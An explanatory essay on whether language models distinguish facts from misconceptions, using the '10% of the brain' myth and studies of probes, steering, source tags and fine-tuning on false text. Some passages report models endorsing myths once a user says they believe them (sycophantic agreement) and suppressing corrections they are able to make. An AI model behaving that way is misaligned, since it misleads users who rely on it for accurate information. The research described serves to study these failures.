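# Can a language model separate facts from misconceptions in its training data and in a conversation?

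## What it would mean to separate facts from misconceptions

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Developers build one by fitting it to an enormous body of writing of widely varying quality, much of it from the web. This writing includes medical textbooks, but also advertisements, forum posts and self-help books that repeat things researchers have long since refuted. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) assume that such a collection inevitably contains errors and half-truths. People also bring their own mistakes to the questions they ask the finished model.

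A misconception is a false claim that many people believe and that therefore appears often in training text. Misconceptions are harder to deal with than ordinary errors because correct statements may far outnumber a rare error, but a misconception can appear more often than its correction. A model could separate misconceptions from facts in how it stores them, in what it computes when it processes a claim, or in what it writes, and it could do one of these without doing the others.

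### The ten-percent claim

One example of a misconception is the claim that humans use only 10% of their brains. Brain scans show activity in every region, even during sleep, and damage to almost any region impairs some ability. Yet 59% of the college-educated participants in a Brazilian survey by Herculano-Houzel believed the claim, according to *Taking an educational psychology course improves neuroscience literacy*. *Dispelling the Myth* (Macdonald, Germine and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 3,877 American adults on 32 statements about the brain. Seven of the statements, including the 10% claim, formed a cluster of "classic" neuromyths, which are misconceptions about brain research and its bearing on education. On average, the general public endorsed 68% of these seven, and people who had taken many university courses on the brain endorsed 46%.

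The claim probably grew out of more credible statements. *Brain Knowledge and the Prevalence of Neuromyths among Prospective Teachers in Greece* mentions the psychologist William James's remark that people draw on only a small part of their mental resources. It also mentions the figure that neurons make up 10% of the brain and glial cells, which support and nourish them, the other 90%. Later cell counts found roughly equal numbers of each, so that figure is wrong too. Training text therefore contains true or half-true statements that closely resemble the false one.

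The 10% claim is also likely to be an easy case, because so many people have debunked it in writing. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compared models with people on myths about autism. The models did well at rejecting well-documented biomedical misconceptions but poorly on myths about the social and emotional side of autism, and overall they endorsed more myths than the human participants did. A model that handles the 10% claim correctly may still fail on a myth that fewer people have debunked.

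### How a language model produces text

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A separate procedure picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses the difference between the distribution a model has learned and the single sample a reader happens to see. This difference showed when Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong.

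In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in real text. For each token, it receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 training passages begin "People use", and that 60 continue with "10% of their brains" and 40 with "all of their brains", with nothing else to tell them apart. If "10%" and "all" are single tokens, the average penalty is lowest, at about 0.67, when the model gives "10%" a probability of 0.6. A model that gave the true continuation a probability of 0.99 would have an average penalty of about 2.77, because the formula doesn't take into account whether a continuation is true. The probabilities do depend on all the preceding text, however, so the model can give "all" a different probability after a page of neurology than after a page of advertising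 for a brain-training course.

Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine how the model computes. Learned knowledge is whatever the model can recall from the weights without help from the prompt. Context is everything the model reads before it produces the next token: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, any documents, and the model's own earlier replies. The weights stay fixed during use, as Lin points out, so a user who insists on the 10% claim for an hour changes only the context. Some products save notes from one conversation and insert them into the context of the next.

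The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. An operation called attention carries information between positions in the text. For the current token, it computes an attention weight for each token up to that point, then adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In "My uncle thinks we use 10% of our brains", attention can carry information from "thinks" to the position of "10%". Another operation transforms the vector at each position separately. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call the intermediate vectors activations. The model computes them anew for each text, using the same learned weights every time.

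A model that has only gone through pretraining is a base model. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of instructions with suitable responses, and then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model towards answers that human raters prefer. Both methods change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so Lin rejects the idea that post-training only filters the output of an unchanged base model.

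### Reading the internal state and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To build a truth probe, researchers collect statements whose truth value they know, run each through the model and record the activation vector h at a chosen layer. They then fit a vector w and a number b so that σ(w·h + b) is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The important score is on statements outside the training set, preferably about other subjects. A successful probe gives a truth direction, which is a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. A good score alone doesn't show whether this direction tracks truth or something correlated with truth, such as familiarity.

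A probe is also separate from the model. It shows that an observer could read the difference from the activations, but not whether the later layers use it.

Researchers test that second point with steering, in which they add a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs and observe whether its behaviour changes. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) used pairs of prompts containing the same false claim, where the first prompt led the model to correct the claim and the second led it to go along. They subtracted the activations at the last token of the second prompt from those of the first, averaged the differences over all pairs and scaled the result to length one to get a vector d. At every step of generation, they then added αd to the residual stream at one middle layer, where α sets the strength. On Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, the correction rate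 rose from 0% to 58.2%.

So the vector has a causal effect, which a probe result alone could not have shown. It is less clear what the vector represents. A vector that runs from agreeing with a claim to correcting it might just make the model disagree more often, whether or not the claim is true. To test this, one can give the steered model true claims and count how many it "corrects".

### Storage, representation and output

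Separation in storage would mean that the weights hold facts and misconceptions in different places or under different labels. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) asked for one passage against and one in favour of each of 50 myths from popular psychology, including the 10% claim. They eventually got both for every myth, though for eight they had to reword the request to get the favourable passage, and they concluded that the weights encode both points of view. That seems right, but the experiment doesn't show whether the two stored views carry labels, since a debater can argue either side of a motion while being sure which is correct.

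Separation in representation means that the difference between true and false claims can be read from the model's activations, even if the weights don't store the two separately. For example, the weights might hold an unlabelled association between "brain" and "10%", along with unlabelled material about scans, strokes and the brain's energy use. When the model processes the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, its layers may combine this information, and the conflict may leave a trace in the residual stream that a probe can detect. The distinction would then exist while the model processes the sentence, even though the weights contain no label for it. Conversely, training might tie the claim firmly to self-help books, but a probe would find nothing if the prompt didn't activate any information about sources.

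A model separates facts from misconceptions in its output when the difference between them governs what it says. A difference that a probe can detect does not guarantee this. A probe might correctly flag the 10% claim as false while the model writes an advertisement based on it, because it was asked for an advertisement. Chen and colleagues call this behaviour correction suppression if the same model corrects the claim when it is presented on its own. Correct answers also do not prove that the model has a general true/false signal. If the training text contains a question hundreds of times together with its debunking, a model can reproduce the debunking by rote and then fail on a myth that nobody has refuted in print.

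Output is the easiest of these to measure, but it is still easy to measure badly. With a neutral prompt, Koopman and Zuccon found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model endorsed 8% of the 50 myths and GPT-4o endorsed 24%, compared with 63% and 51% in the human results they used for comparison. But the correct answer to every item was "false", so a program that always answered "false" would have got a perfect score. *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior* (Richter, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by testing 16 true statements about the brain alongside 20 neuromyths. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 misjudged 26–27% of the myths and 6–17% of the true statements, so they were not simply answering "incorrect" to everything.

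### Kinds of false claim

Not every false claim is a misconception. The birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave are false, but no group of people believes them. Kalai and colleagues argue that training would produce such errors even if the training text contained no mistakes. A misconception can come straight from the text, so it is a different problem and may need different remedies.

Other distinctions concern what a speaker is doing with the claim. A false presupposition is a false claim that a question depends on but doesn't assert. For example, someone who asks how to train the other 90% of the brain presupposes that it is idle. In a stated opinion, the speaker presents the claim as their own view. A belief report attributes the claim to someone, and the report can be true even if the belief is false. In fiction, nobody asserts the claim. The plot of the film *Lucy* (2014) depends on the idea that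 people use only 10% of their brains, so an accurate summary has to repeat it.

An outdated fact was true when its author wrote it. For example, a page from 2015 could correctly list the United Kingdom as a member of the European Union, and nothing in its wording would show that this has since changed. Academic publishers warn authors about models whose training text stops at a certain year. Lin replies that the cutoff matters less if the product around the model searches for current sources, in which case the model has to use the newer fact in its context instead of the older one in its weights.

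Some claims can't be clearly classified as facts or misconceptions. Macdonald and colleagues dropped a statement about fatty acid supplements and school achievement from their survey because research on the supplements had become mixed. Richter and colleagues kept a version of it (that science has proven the benefit) on their list of myths. Every measurement of how often a model accepts misconceptions depends on decisions like these.

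### One claim in seven settings

The 10% claim can reach a model in quite different ways, and what counts as a good answer changes with them.

| Setting | Wording | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Line of web text | "Scientists say that humans use only" | From a base model: whatever the page would most probably say next, quite possibly "10% of their brains" |
| Direct question | "Do humans use only 10% of their brains?" | No, with a short reason |
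| Presupposition | "How do I train the other 90%?" | There is no idle 90%; then help with the likely aim, such as a better memory |
| User's opinion | "I'm convinced we use only 10% of our brains." | Polite disagreement, with the same verdict as for the direct question |
| Belief report | "My uncle believes we use only 10% of our brains. How much does he think lies idle?" | 90%, in his view; a remark that he is mistaken is optional |
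| Writing task | "Write a flyer for my memory course and mention that we use only 10% of our brains." | A flyer that works without the claim, and a sentence telling the user why |
| Line in a novel | "'You use a tenth of your brain,' said the doctor, and slid the pill across the desk." | The next lines of the scene, with no correction |

The claim is false in every row, but only some rows call for a correction. A model that separates facts from misconceptions in its output can still write the false sentence in some contexts, but its verdict must stay the same wherever someone is asking for the facts or is likely to rely on them. This requires the model to track who is claiming what, and to whom, as well as whether the claim is true. The flyer is the most debatable row because the user gave an explicit instruction, but its readers will take the sentence as information.

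Models have done worse when a question presupposes a misconception than when they are asked about it directly. Richter and colleagues turned each neuromyth into a request a teacher might make. For the 10% claim, the teacher wanted exercises to unlock the remaining 90%. Averaged over the 20 myths, between 51% and 66% of replies failed to flag the misconception, depending on the model, roughly double the error rate on the bare statements. Part of the gap may come from the format. The models had to give a verdict on the bare statements but could answer "do not know", which the researchers left out of the count, whereas the teachers' questions were open-ended. Still, when the researchers added a sentence asking the models to correct unsupported assumptions, the error rate fell to 14–24%, so the models must already have been able to make many of the corrections they had omitted.

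A user's stated opinion can also change a model's answer. Koopman and Zuccon put "I truly believe" before each myth, which generally produced more endorsement than a neutral or sceptical prompt. A model shows sycophantic agreement if it answers correctly when the user states no view but endorses a false claim when the user says they believe it.

### How far "merely continuing" goes

A base model's task is to continue text. The question "Do humans use only 10% of their brains?" could appear in many kinds of document, so the likely continuation might be a correct answer, a forum reply that repeats the myth, or the next question in a quiz. Pretraining favours each according to how often similar text continues that way. A base model that repeats the myth may therefore be performing its task well.

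The description is only partly right for an assistant. An assistant still produces one token at a time, but Kalai and colleagues remark that this is no more significant, statistically, than people speaking one word at a time. Post-training shifts the probabilities towards replies that human raters preferred, so they no longer simply mirror how a web page would continue. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that several post-training methods reduce the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The product around the model can change the answer further. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44, though every step was still next-token prediction.

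Pretraining nevertheless shaped the assistant's weights first, and a half-written advertisement in the context still makes more advertising text likely. But even training only to continue text gives a model some reason to tell kinds of text apart. To predict both a neurology lecture and a self-help page well, a base model has to treat the claim that people use only 10% of their brains differently in each, though nothing in the prediction task favours the lecture's treatment of it.

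## What training on mixed-quality text teaches a model about truth

The pretraining loss does not measure truth, so any preference for correct claims must come from patterns in the text. True claims may be more frequent. They may also be easier to predict because they are consistent with one another, or because they tend to appear in sources that a model can learn to recognise.

One might hope to avoid the problem by deleting every false sentence before training. That would remove the misconceptions, but some errors would remain.

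### Errors from error-free text

Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-fitted base model will state some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Their proof turns the language model into a classifier. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones, with |V| and |E| as the number of texts in each. The classifier faces a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are random picks from E. It labels an item valid if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Let err_iiv be the fraction of items it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and let err be the probability that the language model generates an error. Then

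err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining.

For example, a person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, so |V|/|E| is close to zero. If the classifier got 20% of birthday statements wrong and δ was also near zero, at least about 40% of the model's generated birthday statements would be wrong. No model could infer a birthday it has never seen, because birthdays follow no pattern. A related bound implies that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then predict ordinary text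 very badly.

The theorem is of little use for understanding misconceptions, because it assumes that the training text contains no false claims and its bound is useful only when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones. For a claim with one true and one false version, |V|/|E| equals 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, which is why Kalai and colleagues handle true/false questions with separate theorems. They expect real text, with its errors and half-truths, to produce more errors than clean text. But their result doesn't show which version a model is more likely to produce when its training text contains both.

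### One right answer and many wrong ones

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this directly by training transformers, the layered attention networks behind today's language models, from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice in the same step-by-step format, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so neither frequency nor style favoured the correct one. In one corpus, a program put a random error into each wrong solution. In another, it introduced what Krestnikov calls coherent errors by applying a single false rule to every problem of a given type, like a pupil who always forgets to change the sign when moving a term across an equation.

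The usual test of a model's preference for truth compares the correct solution with one wrong solution and counts how often the model gives the correct one a higher probability. Krestnikov points out that this test is biased if an error can take several forms. Suppose a problem has 12 possible errors, the average in his main corpus, and the model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but can't predict which error will appear. If it only copies frequencies, it gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/12, or about 0.042. The correct solution is then 12 times as likely as each wrong one and wins every comparison, even though the model has no preference for truth.

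Krestnikov's remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the errors that the program could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(false₁) + … + P(falseₙ))

In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 12 × 0.5/12) = 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the model had memorised which error went with which problem, because that error would get a probability of 0.5 and the other 11 would get 0. A share above 0.5 therefore indicates a preference that frequency alone can't explain.

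| Parameters (weights) | Pairwise wins, random errors | Share, random errors | Share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model preferred correct solutions to random errors, but only by 9 percentage points over the neutral value of 50%. The preference appeared about four times as large in the pairwise test. Models of all sizes tested showed no preference for correct solutions over those that followed a single false rule.

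The shares below 50% have explanations other than a preference for falsehood. Small models put some probability on strings that never occurred in training, and the formula counts these strings against the correct solution. When Krestnikov trained models on arithmetic with no false solutions, the share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but 64.1% at 3.5 million. The false rule's share fell short for a different reason: its solutions were slightly shorter than the correct ones, and a shorter string tends to get a higher total probability. Among problems whose correct and false solutions were equally long, the share at 86 million parameters was 49.3%.

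Random errors also did less harm when the models had to write solutions themselves. Krestnikov had the models choose the most probable token at each step, then checked their final answers with algebra software. The 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the false rule. When errors are spread across many wrong answers, the correct answer only has to be more probable than each of them separately, so a model can choose it without any preference for truth.

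### The compression explanation

Krestnikov originally explained this pattern by compression. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it, since more predictable text needs fewer bits to encode. Correct solutions all follow from the same mathematical rules, which a model has to store only once, whereas random errors need a separate entry for each problem. A single false rule takes about as much space to store as the true one. If models favour whatever compresses best, they should favour correct answers over random errors but not over coherent errors, and they should disfavour a false rule more strongly the more constants it contains.

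The first version of the paper relied on an experiment with several false rules, in which the program picked one at random for each problem. With the smallest model, moving from one false rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%, as the theory seemed to predict. But the correct answer's share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The pairwise score rose because the second rule divided the false probability between two answers.

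Krestnikov then tried a false rule for multiplication that replaced a·b with a·b + T[|a| mod L], where T is a fixed table of L numbers. The rule always adds the same number when L is 1, but a model has to store 64 constants to predict the error when L is 64. In models with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against the one error in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as L increased. Its share against all the errors the table could have produced fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. The rise therefore came from models that hadn't learned the table and spread the probability they gave to false answers over its entries. After these two failures, Krestnikov withdrew the claim that models favour the truth more strongly when the false alternative takes longer to describe. He still treats compression as a motivation for the experiments, but no longer as a mechanism he has measured.

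A further experiment suggests that the predictability of errors matters. Krestnikov kept the list of possible errors fixed and changed only how the program chose among them. With a model of 474 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 54.9% when the choice was random and 43.4% when it depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, which the model could learn to look up. The contrast persisted up to 3.08 billion parameters. However, against the chosen error alone, the correct solution had a 65.1% share. The low share might mean that the model was less sure of the correct arithmetic, rather than that it had shifted towards the false system.

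Consistent errors don't always go undetected. In one result, the correct solution scored 55.6% against the multiplication rule with L = 1, which is false but perfectly consistent. The rule altered only the first multiplication in a derivation and left the rest correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why this mattered.

### Misconceptions as coherent errors

Popular misconceptions resemble the single false rule more than the random errors. People who misremember a birthday give many different dates, but people who believe the myth that we use only a small part of our brains nearly all give the figure as 10%, so the probability of a false answer isn't split among many alternatives. The myth also leads predictably to other claims, such as that training can unlock the other 90%. These claims may appear together in the same documents, which could help a model tell true text from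 false.

In Krestnikov's experiments, the frequency of coherent errors strongly affected which solution models favoured. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, models favoured it in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, they favoured it in 90%. With random errors, the correct solution kept an advantage even when outnumbered. A model with 86 million parameters, trained on four wrong solutions for every correct one, gave the correct solution 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% that copying frequencies would give. This suggests that what a model learns depends less on how many people are wrong about something than on how many make the same mistake.

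The analogy is limited because only the correct solutions contradicted the false rule in Krestnikov's corpus, whereas the brain myth conflicts with both direct corrections and what a model can learn from text about scans, strokes and energy use. Krestnikov also ran an experiment on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing names throughout so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models then preferred the original paragraph in only 46–49% of pairs. This doesn't show how they would treat the brain myth, because a consistent swap of names keeps most of the relations between facts intact. Most misconceptions disrupt those relations more, and a model trained on a wide range of neurology texts might learn the brain myth less readily than the swapped names. Krestnikov leaves open how models treat competing bodies of real-world knowledge.

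*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known test on real misconceptions, has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance, that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model Lin and colleagues tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for humans. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models do better on most language tasks. They argued that this is expected if models learn false answers from their training text, since a larger model imitates that text more accurately. They recommended fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, selected set of examples) with objectives other than imitation, because simply making models larger looked unpromising.

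Those results describe the models of 2021, such as GPT-3 and GPT-2. FutureAGI, a vendor of evaluation tools, puts models such as GPT-5.x, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.x above 85% on MC2, a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, as of May 2026. MC2 measures how much of the probability on a fixed list of answers goes to the true ones, so this figure isn't comparable to the 58% for freely written answers. It also deserves some caution because it comes from a vendor. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports evidence of contamination, meaning that the benchmark's questions have entered training text, so a high score may reflect memorized answers. The neuromyth results of Richter and colleagues also give some reason for doubt, since the models they tested in 2025 still misjudged about a quarter of the myths.

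Newer tests of factual knowledge mostly measure recall rather than resistance to misconceptions. Google DeepMind's (2025) benchmark suite includes FACTS Parametric, a test in which models answer trivia-style questions without searching the web. These questions can be hard because the fact is rare, even if nobody holds a false belief about it. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* makes a similar point about SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers on which leading models struggled to get more than half right. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues is about errors on rare facts like these. A model could do well on TruthfulQA and badly on SimpleQA, or the other way round.

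### Learning which sources to use

The correct and false claims in the experiments described so far had no signs of their source, but real documents have many. A medical review and an advertisement differ in vocabulary, layout and formality, even without a web address. Krestnikov cites earlier work in which models trained on conflicting claims tended to follow the more formal and better-written text. This tendency would often lead a model to the correct claim, even though it would also favor false claims in well-edited text.

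Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied the effect of an explicit mark. They trained models on invented biographies and estimated how many bits of knowledge each model stored per parameter. One eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies, whose facts each appeared 100 times. The rest came from a pool of 100 million people, most of whom never appeared in training, so the model had almost no chance to learn about them. This junk reduced the useful knowledge stored per parameter up to 20-fold, compared with training on the same number of exposures without junk. Even with 300 exposures, the amount was a third of the junk-free level.

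Allen-Zhu and Li then put a special token at the start of every useful biography, without telling the model that the token marked useful text. With 100 exposures, the loss in stored knowledge shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and with 300 it disappeared. They conclude that adding domain names such as wikipedia.org to ordinary training documents would let models learn on their own which sites are rich in knowledge.

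But the junk in this experiment consisted of facts that appeared too rarely to learn. They weren't false, and they didn't contradict the useful biographies. The token helped the models learn from one group of documents despite the many others in the training data. It would take a different experiment to test whether a model also learns to treat a source as false when it contradicts the rest of the training text.

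In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions about famous people whose names they had replaced with random strings. Separate documents defined these aliases. For example, one document might define "xyz" as Cleopatra, while another contains the question "What did xyz do?" with the answer "queen". Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers in the question documents, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did.

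In a second stage, the researchers trained the same model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. All the new definitions were correct, so the tags were the only reason to treat them differently. When later asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those whose definitions carried the reliable tag. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from each source in the second. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had taught the model something about how to learn. The effect was small but statistically clear over 20 repetitions. It was larger in larger models and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters.

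The researchers also varied how consistently each tag matched its definitions. The model distinguished the two tags more strongly when the match was more consistent. When the match was close but imperfect, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one. A rule of thumb about sources can therefore give a trusted source's occasional mistakes more influence than a distrusted source's true statements. Definitions with the unreliable tag still had some effect, slightly lowering the model's accuracy on the first-stage questions.

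One finding makes "trust" a doubtful description. When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better with definitions that carried a completely new tag than with those that carried the reliable tag. If the model had learned only to trust the reliable source, it shouldn't have done better with an unknown one. The researchers have no explanation for the result, which disappeared when they merged the two stages of training into one.

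Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used real web addresses instead of invented tags. They put each document's domain name before its text for the first 90% of pretraining, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks after this training, compared with 55.7% after standard training on the same amount of text. Standard training needed 50% more text to reach 56.7%.

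The domain names also affected the model's answers. The researchers put a web address in front of commonsense questions, without giving any worked examples. The model got 60.9% right with the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com. It got 53.6% with an address from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 54.7% with no address. The weights were the same in all three cases, so the model could evidently produce some correct answers that it did not give when the context suggested an unsuitable source. Its accuracy on a plain question therefore understated what it had stored.

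These results do not establish that the model sorted websites by truthfulness. Replacing each domain name in training with a random string gave the same average benchmark score, provided that all documents from a site shared the same string. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or may just organise the training text better without learning which groups are good. Adding domain names raised the TruthfulQA score from 35.2% to 38.5%, but this small gain came from a single training run, and standard training with more text or better-selected text reached 37.8%.

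Source labels can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) compares models trained on artificial languages with and without labels before each text. The labelled models were worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short prompt, though they caught up when the prompt was longer. A direct question such as "Do humans use only 10% of their brains?" is a short prompt with no label, so a model that learned to separate sources mainly by their addresses might have trouble identifying which kind of document to continue.

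### Training on text that carries a warning

A random tag can change how much a model learns from a document, but a model can still learn false claims from documents that explicitly label them as false. Orland's *Study finds LLMs persist in treating false claims as true* describes an experiment in which researchers added warnings to documents containing false claims. They put some warnings at the start of a document, stating that all its claims were false, and others with individual sentences, telling the reader not to accept the claim. After fine-tuning on these documents, the models still had a bias towards confidently presenting the claims as true.

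A bias is weaker than a complete failure to register the warnings, and how worrying it is depends partly on its size. Still, the result is consistent with the training loss, because a model lowers its loss on a document containing a false claim by predicting the claim's words, whether or not there is a warning. It could learn that the claim appears in documents with a warning, or learn a simpler association between the subject and the claim. Both make the claim more predictable in training, but only the first would leave the model's answer unaffected when someone later asks a question without the warning in the context.

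This also helps explain why the tags used by Krasheninnikov and colleagues worked. Their model was first trained on many examples in which one tag predicted useful information and the other didn't, so attending to the tag reduced the loss. A human reader can follow a warning in plain English, but fine-tuning doesn't force the model to follow it. Unless other training examples require the model to act differently on marked text, it may learn the warning as just another sentence. The same concern applies to synthetic document fine-tuning, which uses invented documents to implant a belief.

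So a debunking article in training data may do some harm as well as good. The sentence "It is a myth that people use only 10% of their brains" contains the whole myth. An article that also explains the correct picture at length, with evidence from brain scans, injuries and energy use, gives the model something else to predict. The experiment Orland describes doesn't settle whether this makes a large difference to what models later assert.

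### Repeating a falsehood after pretraining

Developers often continue training a finished model on newer text to keep it up to date. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested what happens when this text repeats errors about facts the model has already learned. They used versions of the open model Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and 52 well-established facts, such as that the cheetah is the fastest-running animal. For each fact they chose one plausible false alternative, such as the tiger for the cheetah, and wrote many passages for both versions in the style of news reports, forum posts, encyclopedias and academic papers. The false version of each fact was the same in every passage, so the errors were coherent in Krestnikov's sense.

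They measured the model's preference as

ΔLL = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(false answer | question),

which is negative when the model prefers the falsehood. They also classified the answers that the model wrote. When 10% of the passages were false, models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the passages were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. The proportion of unclear answers stayed at around 25–35%, so the false answers mostly took the place of correct ones. The abstract puts the figure of over 55% at "50–100%" false text, but the detailed results support it only from 90%.

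Krestnikov's models, trained from scratch on equal numbers of correct and coherently false solutions, showed no preference for either. The Qwen models had already learned the facts in pretraining, and after training on an even mixture they still gave the false answer only about a third of the time or less. Earlier learning seems to have helped the models favor true answers, though the measures differ too much for an exact comparison. This advantage didn't last when the later text was almost uniformly false. Answers often stayed stable for a long stretch and then switched suddenly. When all the passages were false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 training steps.

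The training text contained only passages about the 52 facts, and the percentages refer to those passages. In a real update, such passages would make up a tiny part of a much larger and more varied collection. The models were also small by current standards. Prolonged training made them much worse at choosing sensible continuations of everyday situations. When the researchers asked for justifications of false answers, the models at first gave fluent but false explanations, such as that helium has four protons, and later in training produced repetitive fragments. Their TruthfulQA scores mostly stayed stable, so a test of common misconceptions can miss new false beliefs about subjects it doesn't cover.

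Churina and colleagues also looked for the change inside the models. They used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's residual stream into token probabilities as if it had come from the last layer. When at least half of the passages were false, the average preference for the falsehood developed mainly in layers 25 to 36. The researchers then replaced activations in the altered model with those the original model produced on the same question, which restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases. The altered model's remaining layers could therefore still use the right information, but that information came from the original model, so the result doesn't show that the altered model had kept the fact.

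The logit lens gives more direct evidence on that point, and the results vary by question. For one question, about the zebra and the okapi, the false answer was already ahead at layer 9. For the question about the fastest animal, "cheetah" stayed ahead in the intermediate activations until layer 26, where "tiger" overtook it. In that case, the altered model still distinguished the correct answer from the false one internally after training had changed its output. However, the logit lens compares the probabilities of two words, so it can't show whether the model represented either answer as true.

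## How an internal true/false signal can arise without labels

Training text doesn't label its claims as true or false, but a model could still predict it better by keeping track of truth if false claims tend to occur together. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to write that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict what comes next. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" for the idea that true statements in natural text tend to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones.

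Ravfogel and colleagues generated artificial text without clues about the source, such as web addresses and writing style, so that the truth of one claim was the only clue to whether the next was true.

### What one hidden bit is worth

Each training example has four tokens, x y x′ y′. Here x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Every subject x has exactly one correct attribute, g(x). For each example, the program that generates the text tosses a weighted coin, T, and does not show the model the result. With probability ρ, T = 1 and both attributes are correct. Otherwise, T = 0 and the program draws both attributes at random from A, the set of all attributes.

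Take a model that has memorised every correct attribute but ignores the first pair when it predicts y′. The best it can do is give the correct attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A| and each of the others (1 − ρ)/|A|. A model that also inferred T would pay no penalty when T = 1, because it could predict y′ with certainty. When T = 0 it would spread its probability evenly and pay log₂|A| bits. As the number of attributes grows, the difference between the two models' average penalties approaches

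H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

This is the binary entropy of ρ, which measures how uncertain the coin toss is. For ρ = 0.5, it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. For ρ = 0.99, it is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. Tracking truth therefore helps most when true and false examples are equally common, and very little when almost everything is true.

A model that knows the facts can infer T almost perfectly from the first pair. If the attribute is wrong, T must be 0. If it is correct, T is very likely 1, because a random draw picks the correct attribute with a probability of only 1/|A|.

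### How a mismatch becomes a linear signal

To use the first pair, the model has to compare the attribute it recalls with the one it reads. Ravfogel and colleagues analysed this comparison in a one-layer transformer whose attention averages information from the tokens so far. In their simplest version, every token has its own coordinates in the vector, so each token's exact contribution is visible.

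After training, the subject x adds its recalled attribute g(x) to the residual stream and subtracts x itself. The attribute y adds the subject it belongs to, written g⁻¹(y), and subtracts y. Leaving out the coefficients, the sum is

(g(x) − y) + (g⁻¹(y) − x).

For "France, Paris", both brackets are zero. For "France, Rome", the sum is Paris − Rome + Italy − France, and nothing cancels. A false pair therefore leaves a longer vector than a true pair does.

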